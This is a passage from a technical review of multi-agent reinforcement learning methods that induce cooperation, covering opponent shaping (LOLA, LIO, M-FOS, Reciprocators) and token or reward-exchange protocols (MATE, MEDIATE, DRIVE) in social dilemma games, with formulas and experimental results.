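Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how a co-player learns. LIO agents do it with rewards. Foerster and colleagues had already done it without any, in Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent chooses its policy to do well against the co-player as it will be after one more learning step. For two agents, its update is approximately

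$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \beta_1 \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \beta_1 \beta_2 \left( \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 \right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two agents' expected returns, $\beta_1$ is agent 1's learning rate, and $\beta_2$ is the rate it assumes for agent 2. Without the last term, this is the ordinary update. In that term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ is how agent 1's return changes as agent 2's policy shifts, and $\nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ is how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

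In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the first section, the last term is zero. Cooperating lowers agent 2's payoff by exactly 1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's moves cannot change the direction of agent 2's learning. When the game is repeated, agent 1 can change it by cooperating only after agent 2 has cooperated. Cooperating then raises agent 2's total payoff, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more.

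With exact gradients, 81% of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, and the average reward for LOLA agents was −1.06 per round, against −1.98 for naive learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled episodes, 66% learned tit-for-tat and the average reward was −1.17. In the Coin game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

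A LOLA agent uses the same moves to earn reward and to influence its co-player, so the two aims can conflict. A LIO agent can walk to the door and reward its co-player for pulling the lever at the same time. LOLA also relies on a prediction of the co-player's update, while LIO agents wait for the update and then measure its effect. However, LIO works only where agents can add to each other's rewards, which LOLA does not require. When Yang and colleagues gave LOLA agents an action for giving rewards in Escape Room, the agents solved the game in only some runs. In the one-sided version, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner succeeded in 2 of 20 runs.

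### Why two LIO agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients and no memory of earlier rounds reach mutual cooperation. Let the recipient cooperate with probability *p*, and let the giver pay it $x_C$ for cooperating and $x_D$ for defecting. Since cooperating costs the recipient 1, its update is

$$\hat p = p + \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\,(x_C - x_D - 1)$$

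where γ is the discount factor and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted rounds. As with the promised payment in the first section, the recipient cooperates more once the difference between the two payments exceeds 1.

The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 per round to the giver, whether the giver cooperates or defects. The chain rule therefore gives

$$x_C \leftarrow x_C + \frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad x_D \leftarrow x_D - \frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

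where κ is the learning rate of the incentive function. Every update widens the gap between the two payments by the same amount. Sooner or later the gap passes 1, and from then on the recipient moves towards cooperation until it always cooperates. The same happens in the other direction, because each agent is both giver and recipient.

The proof leaves out the cost of giving incentives, so nothing stops the gap from growing. Yang and colleagues also left it out of the matching experiment by setting its weight to zero. Their agents could remember the previous round and estimated their gradients from sampled episodes. Over 20 runs, pairs came close to the best total of −2 per round. Both results show that LIO agents can find the right incentives when giving them is free.

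### What happens when givers have to pay

Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, redid the analysis with zero-sum transfers. Each agent now lost what it gave. The payment for defecting still fell to zero, but the payment for cooperating no longer always rose. For the payoffs used here, it changes in proportion to

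$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma} - \hat p$$

The first term is the benefit of raising the payment by one unit. The recipient's probability of cooperating rises by β/(1 − γ), and its cooperation is worth 2 to the giver. The second term is the cost of the extra unit, which the giver pays every time the recipient cooperates. When both agents start out identical, cooperation lasts only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost when *p* reaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, this requires a learning rate of at least 0.005.

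The simulations matched the condition. With a learning rate of 0.004, the payment rose when the recipient cooperated less than 80% of the time and fell when it cooperated more, so the payment and the cooperation rate kept oscillating. At 0.005, the agents cooperated fully and the payment settled at 2.5. At 0.006, the payment rose to its cap of 3.

The true threshold for the learning rate is probably higher, because the update that Sun and colleagues derived omits a cost. A larger payment makes the recipient cooperate more often, so the giver also has to pay the existing amount more often. Once $x_D$ is zero, this adds a cost of $\beta x_C/(1-\gamma)$. Full cooperation needs a payment of at least 1, so with this cost included, the learning rate has to be at least 0.01.

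The recipient's learning rate affects which incentives a LIO agent learns to give, even though giving up 1.5 to gain 2 is worthwhile however slowly the recipient learns. The change in the recipient's behaviour lasts for many episodes, but the agent credits its incentive only with the effect of one update. If the recipient learns slowly, one update brings the agent almost nothing, while the agent gives up the full 1.5 at once.

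This also helps explain why the cost is hard to set in LIO itself. The incentive function's full objective is $J_i - \alpha L$, where *L* is the discounted sum of all the rewards the agent gave in the first episode and α is the weight on that cost. Yang and colleagues apply the cost only to the incentive function because the policy does not decide what to give. They found that results depend heavily on α. If α is too large, the cost pushes all incentives to zero before any agent has learned what those incentives do. If α is zero, agents may keep giving rewards that serve no purpose.

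In the Escape Room example, offering one more unit of reward gains the giver roughly 11β, which is 0.0011 at the learning rate of 0.0001 that LIO's policies used in that game. It also subtracts α*p* from the giver's objective. For a recipient that pulls the lever half the time, the reward therefore grows only if α is below about 0.002. Neural networks do not turn parameter changes into probabilities this simply, but Yang and colleagues report that α values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. At these values, the giver's objective subtracts only a thousandth or less of the reward it gives. In Escape Room, they trained the part of the objective that discourages giving with a separate optimizer, at a tenth of the learning rate for the benefit part. They suggest an adaptive α but did not develop one.

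### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best totals of 9 and 8 in the 20 runs. Some agents pulled the lever and one left through the door. Agents that ended up at the lever had received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The agent at the door received almost nothing by the end, because rewarding it brought the others no benefit and still counted against them.

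In the one-sided version, a LIO giver paired with an ordinary learner quickly reached a total reward near 9. The recipient's average reward stayed between −1 and 0, less than it would have received by never moving. The giver did not have to keep offering rewards above 1, because the recipient already tended to choose the lever and had become less likely to try anything else.

Yang and colleagues then tested LIO in Cleanup with two agents, on a small map and a larger, harder one. They simplified the game by removing the tagging beam and fixing which way agents face. They also gave the incentive function a direct signal of which agents had fired their cleaning beam. Across five runs per map, LIO agents collected clearly more reward than independent learners and agents with inequity aversion. They came close to a centralized learner trained on the joint reward, which served as an approximate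 upper bound.

The gain came from a division of labour in which one agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Independent learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. According to the project page, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, the inequity-averse agents cooperated to some extent but did not fully specialize.

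The incentives were less stable than they appear from the totals. Around episode 30,000 on the small map, one agent that had been cleaning consistently temporarily stopped, which Yang and colleagues attribute to rewards for the wrong actions. They also tested the apple collector's incentive function at different points in training with three scripted partners: one that cleaned successfully, one that fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one that moved around in the river without cleaning. In tests up to episode 35,000, the collector rewarded the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses.

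Yang and colleagues suggest that the incentive function had "forgotten" the difference because the real partner no longer missed. Training corrects an incentive function only for actions that recipients still take, so a working function depends on partners that sometimes misbehave. In Escape Room, agents kept taking at least 10% of their actions at random with two players and at least 30% with three, and the incentives stayed accurate. In Cleanup, the minimum was 5%.

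Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested LIO for this kind of weakness in Cleanup. They found it sensitive to how much structure was built into the incentive function and to whether agents started in random positions. When they froze the learned incentive functions and let the agents explore afresh, the incentives did not reliably keep the system stable. LIO's good results therefore seem to depend on incentives that change along with the recipients, and the final incentive function may be of little use on its own. This may also partly explain why LIO did so poorly in Kong and colleagues' larger Cleanup games.

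### Modelling the co-player instead of reading its parameters

In its basic form, LIO needs every recipient's parameters and gradients, which a self-interested co-player has no reason to share. Yang and colleagues therefore built a decentralized version. After each episode, an agent estimates its co-player's policy parameters by finding those that make the co-player's observed actions most likely. It then simulates the co-player's update with these parameters and differentiates through the simulation. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but learned more slowly than the basic one.

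The agent still has to know what its co-player observes, what reward it earns, and that it learns by policy gradient. Yang and colleagues argue that this knowledge is available wherever incentives make sense, since an agent can't sensibly reward behaviour it doesn't observe. But knowing a co-player's action is a much weaker requirement than knowing its reward and learning rule.

LOLA can work much less well when its model of the co-player is inaccurate. When LOLA agents had to estimate their co-player's parameters in Coin, the share of their collected coins that matched their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%. An observer cannot recover a neural network's true parameters from its actions, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds that modern learners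 are even harder to simulate because they adapt the step size for each parameter, replay old experience in random order, and add bonuses for exploring.

### Looking further ahead without knowing the learning rule

Later researchers mostly dropped the simulated update. Their methods shape co-players through ordinary moves, as LOLA does, so none of them directly replaces LIO's incentive function. They do address LIO's two main weaknesses, which are that it needs to know the recipient's learning rule and looks only one update ahead.

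*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the co-player's whole learning process as a larger game. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the method, M-FOS, the state of this game is both agents' current policies, the shaping agent's action is its next policy, and its reward is its return in the following episode. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximize the sum of these rewards over many of the co-player's updates, without knowing how the co-player learns. This method resembles Yang and colleagues' slow giver, but the M-FOS agent can change its behaviour while the co-player is learning.

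Looking further ahead did not make M-FOS agents more cooperative. Against a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS first played something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched between extortion and open defection. Zhou and colleagues also point out that M-FOS has to train against co-players that it can repeatedly reset to their starting point, which real co-players would be unlikely to allow.

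Zhou and colleagues proposed agents called Reciprocators, which need neither resets nor a model of the co-player's learning rule. A Reciprocator measures how much an action of agent *i* raised or lowered the expected return of agent *j*, compared with what *i* would have done on average. Call this the influence $I_{i \to j}$. LASE uses a similar comparison to decide how much to give. The Reciprocator *c* keeps a running balance of influence with its co-player *i*:

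$$B(t) = B(t-1) + I_{i \to c}(t) - I_{c \to i}(t)$$

The balance is positive if the co-player has helped the Reciprocator more than the Reciprocator has helped the co-player. At each step, the Reciprocator adds a bonus of $B(t-1) \cdot I_{c \to i}(t)$ to its own reward, which rewards it for helping the co-player when the balance is positive and for harming the co-player when the balance is negative.

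This solves the problem that made ordinary learners stop giving in Escape Room. The bonus arrives in the same episode as the action, so ordinary reinforcement learning can credit the action for it. The co-player needs no special design either, because its helpful actions lead to higher returns and its own learning rule makes them more likely.

Zhou and colleagues paired several kinds of agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives average rewards against a naive learner. If both agents always cooperated, each would get −1.

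| Agent paired with a naive learner | Its own reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

All three methods changed how the naive learner behaved, but only the Reciprocator brought the pair close to full cooperation. When M-FOS played a Reciprocator, M-FOS scored slightly higher, with −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In Coin, two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, while Zhou and colleagues cite about 2 for LOLA agents that had to model their co-player.

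Reciprocators rely on seeing the full state and every agent's rewards, and on designers setting the bonus's weight by hand. The bonus can also fade when a naive learner becomes predictable, because its actions then match what the Reciprocator expects and its measured influence falls to zero. The Reciprocator then drifts towards exploiting the learner, which starts defecting again, and the bonus returns. LASE's gifts also shrink as cooperation becomes normal, for the same reason.

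Another method, Advantage Alignment, reaches a similar rule from the mathematics of opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. An advantage, $A^i$, measures how much better an action turned out for agent *i* than its usual behaviour. The agent trains on a modified advantage:

$$A^{*}_i(t) = A^i(t) + \lambda\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \sum_{k < t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^i(k) \right) A^j(t)$$

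The inner sum adds up how well things have gone for agent *i* so far, and λ sets the strength of the shaping. An agent that has done well becomes more likely to repeat actions that also benefit its co-players, while one that has done badly becomes more likely to repeat actions that hurt them. Unlike a Reciprocator's balance, the sum does not separate the effects of a co-player's actions from other causes. But the formula works with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and it handles more than two agents, continuous actions, and agents that see only part of the state.

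Language models can shape co-players too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), shapers had to cooperate for longer before they could exploit co-players that began as defectors.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the separate learning step. They trained sequence models, networks that read the history of the episode, against a varied set of co-players. The agents learned to infer during an episode what kind of co-player they faced and to adjust their behaviour without changing their parameters. An agent that adapts this fast can respond to good or bad treatment within the same episode. Its co-player can then learn from the response by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no assumption about how the other agent learns. Weis and colleagues consider this a scalable way to get cooperation from independently trained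 agents, provided the co-players in training are varied enough.

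## Can agents reach cooperation by exchanging tokens under a fixed protocol?

A LIO agent has to learn, over many episodes, which rewards change its co-players' behaviour. Under a fixed protocol, designers decide in advance when agents send each other reward and how agents calculate the amount, so the agents only have to learn how to act in the game. An agent that follows such a protocol usually signals how well it is doing, rather than judging what its co-players did, and the signal changes its co-players' rewards.

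### Peer evaluation signals

Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, had each agent compare every step of the game with its own expectations:

$$z_k = r_k + \gamma \max_{u} Q_k(o'_k, u) - Q_k(o_k, u_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is agent *k*'s extrinsic reward, $Q_k(o_k, u_k)$ is the return it expected from its action, and the middle term is the discounted return it now expects from the next observation $o'_k$ onwards. The whole expression is a temporal-difference error, which is positive if the step went better than the agent expected. Agent *k* sends this error to its peers, normally the agents it can observe. Each recipient averages the signals it gets, multiplies the average by a weight β, and adds the result to its own reward.

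Hostallero and colleagues tested a fixed protocol for exchanging tokens in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each agent 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. By the end of training, the exchanged signals added about 0.1 to an agent's reward for cooperating and subtracted about 2.9 for defecting. Defecting lowers the co-player's reward by 3 in this game, so the penalty nearly equaled the harm, and cooperation became the better choice whatever the co-player did.

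Each agent needed two networks, one trained on the reshaped reward to choose actions and one trained on the extrinsic reward to produce the signals. In a pursuit game, agents with a single network for both jobs learned to save their own energy instead of hunting together. Hostallero and colleagues suggest that a bad evaluation early in training spread to other agents, because an agent's evaluations of others depended on those it had received. They designed the method for agents with some willingness to cooperate. A recipient accepts the signal and cannot answer it.

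### How agents exchange tokens in MATE

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, added an answer. In their protocol, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents exchange tokens of a fixed value *x* after every step:

1. Each agent checks whether its situation has improved. If it has, the agent sends a token worth *x* to every neighbour, meaning every agent within communication range. This is the request.
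2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own extrinsic reward and checks whether its situation has improved with the token included. If it has, the neighbour replies with +*x*, and otherwise with −*x*.

Agent *i* then learns from

$$r_i^{\text{total}} = r_i^{\text{ext}} + \max(\text{requests received}) + \min(\text{replies received})$$

where either term is zero if no such message arrived. However many neighbours an agent has, it gains at most one request token and one reply token per step, so the exchange changes its reward by between −*x* and +2*x*. One dissatisfied neighbour is enough to make the reply term negative. Phan and colleagues chose the minimum for this reason, since in a sum many satisfied neighbours could outvote a single harmed one.

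Phan and colleagues tried two tests for improvement. MATE-rew compares an agent's latest reward with its average so far in the episode. MATE-TD uses the temporal-difference error

$$r_i + \gamma V_i(\text{next}) - V_i(\text{now})$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's learned estimate of its future return. In both tests a result of exactly zero counts as an improvement, so agents in a steady and satisfactory situation keep thanking each other. Neither test requires an agent to know its co-players' actions, rewards or learning rules.

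### When a token removes the dilemma

Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for exploiting a cooperator and *S* for being exploited. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma these are −1, −2, 0 and −3.

If both agents cooperate, each sends a request and accepts the other's, so each gains 2*x*. If only one cooperates, the defector is pleased and sends a token. The cooperator gains *x*, finds that this does not make up for its loss, and replies with −*x*. Two defectors do worse than they expected and send nothing. Altmann and colleagues, in their work on changing rewards, give the resulting payoffs:

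| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *R* + 2*x*, *R* + 2*x* | *S* + *x*, *T* − *x* |
| **Defect** | *T* − *x*, *S* + *x* | *P*, *P* |

Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator if *R* + 2*x* ≥ *T* − *x*, and a best reply to a defector if *S* + *x* ≥ *P*. Both conditions hold when

$$x \geq \max\left(P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right)$$

For the usual payoffs the two thresholds are 1 and one third, so the token must be worth at least 1. Doubling every payoff doubles the thresholds but leaves the dilemma the same. The next table gives an agent's total reward with a token of 1.

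| Agent's choice | Usual payoffs | Doubled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | −1 + 2 = 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Cooperate with a defector | −3 + 1 = −2 | −6 + 1 = −5 |
| Defect against a defector | −2 | −4 |

With the usual payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. With doubled payoffs, defecting is better against a defector, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the co-player cooperates at least half the time. If the payoffs more than triple, defecting is also better against a cooperator, and the token no longer prevents the dilemma.

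Unlike the formula, the pseudocode in the 2022 paper sets the reply term to zero before taking the minimum, so a positive reply would never count. Cooperators would then get *R* + *x*, and the second threshold would be (*T* − *R*)/2. For the usual payoffs, the token would still have to be at least 1.

The payoff table also depends on what the agents expect. If both choose at random and the token is worth 1, an average round is worth −1 to each agent, tokens included. Mutual cooperation meets that expectation, exploiting a cooperator exceeds it, and the other two outcomes fall short, so the agents exchange tokens exactly as the table assumes. But two agents that have defected for a long time expect −2 and receive −2. Their error is zero, which the protocol counts as an improvement, so they send each other tokens for defecting. They would not do this in every round, because agents train their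 value estimates on total reward and so come to expect tokens. Even so, the table is more accurate for agents that still mix both actions than for agents that have settled into defection.

### How MATE performed

In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) tested MATE with a token of 1 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with six and twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 5,000 epochs of ten episodes and measured performance by the collective return.

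In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE-TD did as well as LIO and LOLA, while naive learners, agents with gifting actions and MATE-rew agents ended in mutual defection. MATE-rew may have failed because its short-term test compares rewards with an average over the current episode. That average adapts within a few rounds, so a defecting pair soon treats a reward of −2 as normal and begins to exchange tokens.

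In Coin, MATE-TD had the highest collective return and the largest share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour. LIO came second. With two agents, LIO earned about as much as LOLA but had a lower share of matching coins. Phan and colleagues interpret this as one LIO agent collecting most of the coins and rewarding the other for staying away.

In Harvest with six agents, MATE-TD, LIO, gifting and naive learning all did about equally well. With twelve agents, MATE-TD reached the highest return and maintained it, while the other methods improved at first and then slowly declined as agents tagged each other to keep the apples for themselves.

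MATE-TD was also the best-performing token protocol in the quantum-circuit experiments of Kölle and colleagues. The short-term test again did worse, with only a moderate collective return.

### Rule-breakers and lost messages

In these experiments, every agent follows the protocol because its training code includes it. Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent does not. In one version, that agent ignored the protocol and learned only from its extrinsic reward. In another, it sent no requests, so no neighbour could send it a negative reply. In the last, it sent requests but ignored the replies.

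In Coin with four agents, all three kinds of rule-breaking reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than naive learners. An agent that ignored the protocol entirely reduced cooperation the most. In Harvest with twelve agents, none of the three made a difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to local communication, since Harvest agents exchange tokens only with agents in view, while Coin agents exchange them with everyone.

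These results cover the group as a whole, so they do not show whether the rule-breaker earned more than it would have by complying, which is what would tempt a selfish agent. The payoff table partly answers this. A defector that sends no request gets *T* instead of *T* − *x*, while a cooperator that sends none loses a reply worth *x*. Opting out therefore benefits exactly the agents that the negative reply is meant to deter.

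Phan and colleagues also dropped messages at random. Sending a request, receiving it, sending a reply and receiving the reply each failed with the same probability, set to 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. An exchange needs all four steps to succeed, so it is completed 66% of the time at the lowest failure rate and 0.16% of the time at the highest.

| Game | Effect of lost messages on MATE-TD |
|---|---|
| Coin, 4 agents | Cooperation fell from a 10% failure rate upwards, but at least half of the coins agents collected were always their own colour |
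| Harvest, 12 agents | Little change up to a 40% failure rate, then a sharp drop at 80% |

In Coin, LIO agents collected their own colour 30% to 40% of the time under the same failures, compared with the 25% expected of an agent that ignores colour. MATE-TD agents kept a clear lead even when almost no negative replies could get through. A request needs only two successful steps, so 4% of requests still arrived at the highest failure rate. The remaining cooperation may have come mostly from these requests, which reward an agent when its co-players are doing well.

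### Choosing the value of the token

Phan and colleagues varied the token's value from 0.25 to 4. In Harvest with twelve agents, values from 0.5 to 2 worked well. At 0.25, agents gathered greedily because the tokens did not make up for holding back. At 4, agents in sight of each other earned more by standing around exchanging tokens than by collecting apples. In Coin with four agents, only a token of 1 gave a high collective return. With any other tested value, the agents did worse than agents that moved at random. When the token was larger than 1, a single agent often bribed the others to move away and took the coins itself.

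The condition derived above sets only a minimum for the token, but MATE also needs a maximum. A neighbour adds the token to its reward before deciding how to reply, so a large enough token can make an exploited agent accept and send a positive reply to the agent that harmed it.

*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2025) tested MATE with a token of 1 in two-agent Coin, with all rewards cut to a tenth. The victim of a stolen coin then loses 0.2, which the token more than makes up for. The dilemma is unchanged and the minimum token is ten times smaller, but MATE agents collected their own colour only 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for naive learners.

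They also let the two agents use different token values in the usual Coin game. Cooperation was highest when both used 1 or both used 2. It was lower when one used 1 and the other 2, and it fell further as the gap widened, because the agent with the larger token value influences its co-player more than its co-player influences it.

A protocol therefore needs a token that fits the rewards and that all agents share. MEDIATE finds one in two steps. Each agent first updates a token value of its own after every epoch:

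$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; x_i + \alpha\, \frac{\tilde V_i^{\text{new}} - \tilde V_i^{\text{old}}}{\tilde V_i^{\text{old}}}\, |r_i^{\min}|\right)$$

Here $\tilde V_i$ is the agent's typical value estimate over an epoch, $r_i^{\min}$ is the lowest extrinsic reward it has received, and α is a step size of 0.1. All tokens start at 0.1. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the relative change in value the same and make $r_i^{\min}$ ten times larger, so the token would grow in proportion. Adding a constant to every reward would change both quantities, and therefore the token, even though the dilemma stays the same. The formula also doesn't account for greed or fear, so it does not guarantee a token above the minimum.

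The agents then use additive secret sharing to agree on the average of their tokens without revealing them. Each agent splits its token into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each neighbour. It then adds the piece it kept to the ones it received and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to the total of all the tokens. For example, if three agents have tokens of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, the announced sums add up to 3.0, and dividing by three gives the average, 1.0.

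| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's token | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| B's token | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C's token | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Announced sum | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

The sums add up to 3, so all three agents use the average, 1, as their token. No agent has seen another's token or the value estimates behind it. With only two agents, each can work out the other's token from the average and its own, so the tokens are no longer private.

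MEDIATE has two variants. In the synchronized one, an agent replaces its own token with the agreed one before the next update. In the isolated one, it keeps updating its own token and uses the agreed one only for the exchange. AutoMATE updates the tokens without the agreement step. The next table gives the results after 5,000 epochs, averaged over eight runs. For Coin, it lists the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour.

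| Method | Coin, 2 agents, rewards cut to a tenth | Coin, 6 agents | Harvest, 6 agents: collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronized | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| AutoMATE | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Naive learning | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

An adaptive token clearly helped when the rewards were small. With six agents in Coin, MEDIATE's advantage over MATE is uncertain because its results had a margin of 0.16. Agreeing on a token mattered there, since AutoMATE, which skips that step, barely beat naive learning. We can learn little about any method from Harvest with six agents because naive learners already did well.

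When Kölle and colleagues used quantum-circuit agents, MEDIATE's tokens settled near 0.7 and its variants cooperated in 73% to 83% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, somewhat less than MATE-TD, which fixes the token at 1. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, made the token adaptive in another way. Their agents share how much their situations have improved and penalize themselves when rewards are unequal. In a test with four agents, they learned faster than agents using MATE.

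### DRIVE: exchanging differences in reward

Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), a protocol by Altmann and colleagues, keeps the request and the reply but replaces the token with amounts taken from the agents' own rewards.

An agent whose temporal-difference error is zero or positive sends its latest reward $r_i$ to its neighbours. Neighbour *j* subtracts this from its own average reward in the current epoch, $\bar r_j$, and replies with the difference:

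$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i$$

The reply is negative if the requester is doing better than the neighbour usually does. Each agent adds the lowest reply it received to its reward and subtracts the lowest reply it sent.

Suppose that one agent has been exploiting the other for the whole epoch. The defector reports *T* and the victim's average is *S*, so the reply is *S* − *T*. The defector ends up with *T* + (*S* − *T*) = *S*, and the victim with *S* − (*S* − *T*) = *T*. The two agents have swapped payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, their rewards are equal, the replies are zero and nothing changes. With the usual numbers, the game becomes:

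| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 if it cooperates and −3 if it defects; against a defector, it gets 0 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects. Cooperation is dominant because *R* > *S* and *T* > *P*, which hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number *c* and adding a constant *b* multiplies every reply by *c*, while *b* cancels, so the order of the payoffs stays the same.

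With two agents, the exchange is a zero-sum transfer when only one of them sends a request. With more agents, it can increase the total reward. If one agent exploits two others, it loses the difference once but each victim gains it, so the total rises from −6 to −3.

### What the proof assumes

The swap occurs only when the victim's average reward equals *S*, as it does under steady exploitation. In general, the defector reports *T*, receives $\bar r_j - T$ and ends up with the victim's average reward, $\bar r_j$, however much it gained by defecting. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, a defection in round ten lowers the victim's average to −1.2. The defector therefore gets −1.2 in that round, only slightly worse than the −1 it would have got by cooperating.

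A single defection still leads to further losses for the defector, because it raises the defector's average and lowers the victim's, and both gaps persist. If the agents go back to cooperating and both keep sending requests, the defector loses 3/*n* in round *n* and its co-player gains the same amount. After one defection in round ten, these losses total about 8 points by round 150, before discounting. DRIVE therefore deters occasional defection too, but mostly through small later losses that the learner has to trace back to the defection.

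Altmann and colleagues also assume that the defector sends a request and its victim does not. If the victim sends one too, the defector's payoff falls from −3 to −6, so the assumption about the victim is harmless. But a defector that sends no request keeps the full temptation payoff. The proof concerns only incentives, and Altmann and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that learning converges on cooperation.

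The result on changing rewards requires all agents to face the same *c* and *b* throughout an epoch. Altmann and colleagues cite sensor wear as one reason rewards might change, but sensors seldom wear at the same rate in every agent. If one agent's rewards doubled and its neighbour's did not, the difference between their rewards would no longer show who was exploiting whom.

### DRIVE against LIO, MATE and inequity aversion

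Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. When rewards did not change, DRIVE and MATE led in Coin and Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-agent Coin and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE was competitive with all the other methods.

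They then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

| Change | Effect on rewards |
|---|---|
| Linear increase | Grow steadily to five times their original size |
| Exponential decay | Shrink to about 2% of their original size |
| Stepwise increase | Ten times larger from the start, rising in steps |
| Damped cosine | Swing up and down while shrinking, and come close to zero three times |

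The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the damped cosine, its cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, because nearly equal payoffs give agents no reason to cooperate, and then quickly recovered. MATE withstood only the linear increase, and only in Harvest. In all other cases its cooperation fell sharply, sometimes below that of naive learners. LIO got worse in every game except Coin with four agents. The changes did not affect the naive learners, because all methods rescaled their returns to the same mean and spread in every epoch.

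Some of these failures follow from the size of the incentives. MATE kept its token of 1 throughout, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that token stops working completely once rewards are more than three times their usual size. Altmann and colleagues capped LIO's incentives at 3 in that game, so beyond the same point LIO could not reward a recipient enough to make it cooperate. Under the stepwise increase, rewards were past that point from the first epoch. The experiments confirm that fixed amounts fail when rewards change, but they did not include MEDIATE, so they do not show how DRIVE compares with a token that adapts.

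Inequity aversion did poorly even without any change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this was because its penalty for being better off was set too low. An agent that was better off than its co-player lost 5% of the difference, which is 0.15 for exploiting a cooperator. Exploiting raised its payoff by 1, so the penalty would have had to be at least a third of the difference to remove the temptation.

### What if agents withhold or misreport?

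Altmann and colleagues analysed how DRIVE behaves when some agents do not comply, but did not test this in training. In a larger group, a defector is still penalized if at least one neighbour replies truthfully, because the lowest reply counts. Every agent therefore needs at least one compliant neighbour for the penalty to work, and the penalty does not shrink as the group grows.

This protects only against agents that fail to answer. Punishment also depends on the defector sending a request, which it has no reason to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that sends no request gets 0 instead of −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of mutual exchange, but this game has no such benefits, since the replies between two cooperating agents are zero. They acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent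 that both defects and sends no requests.

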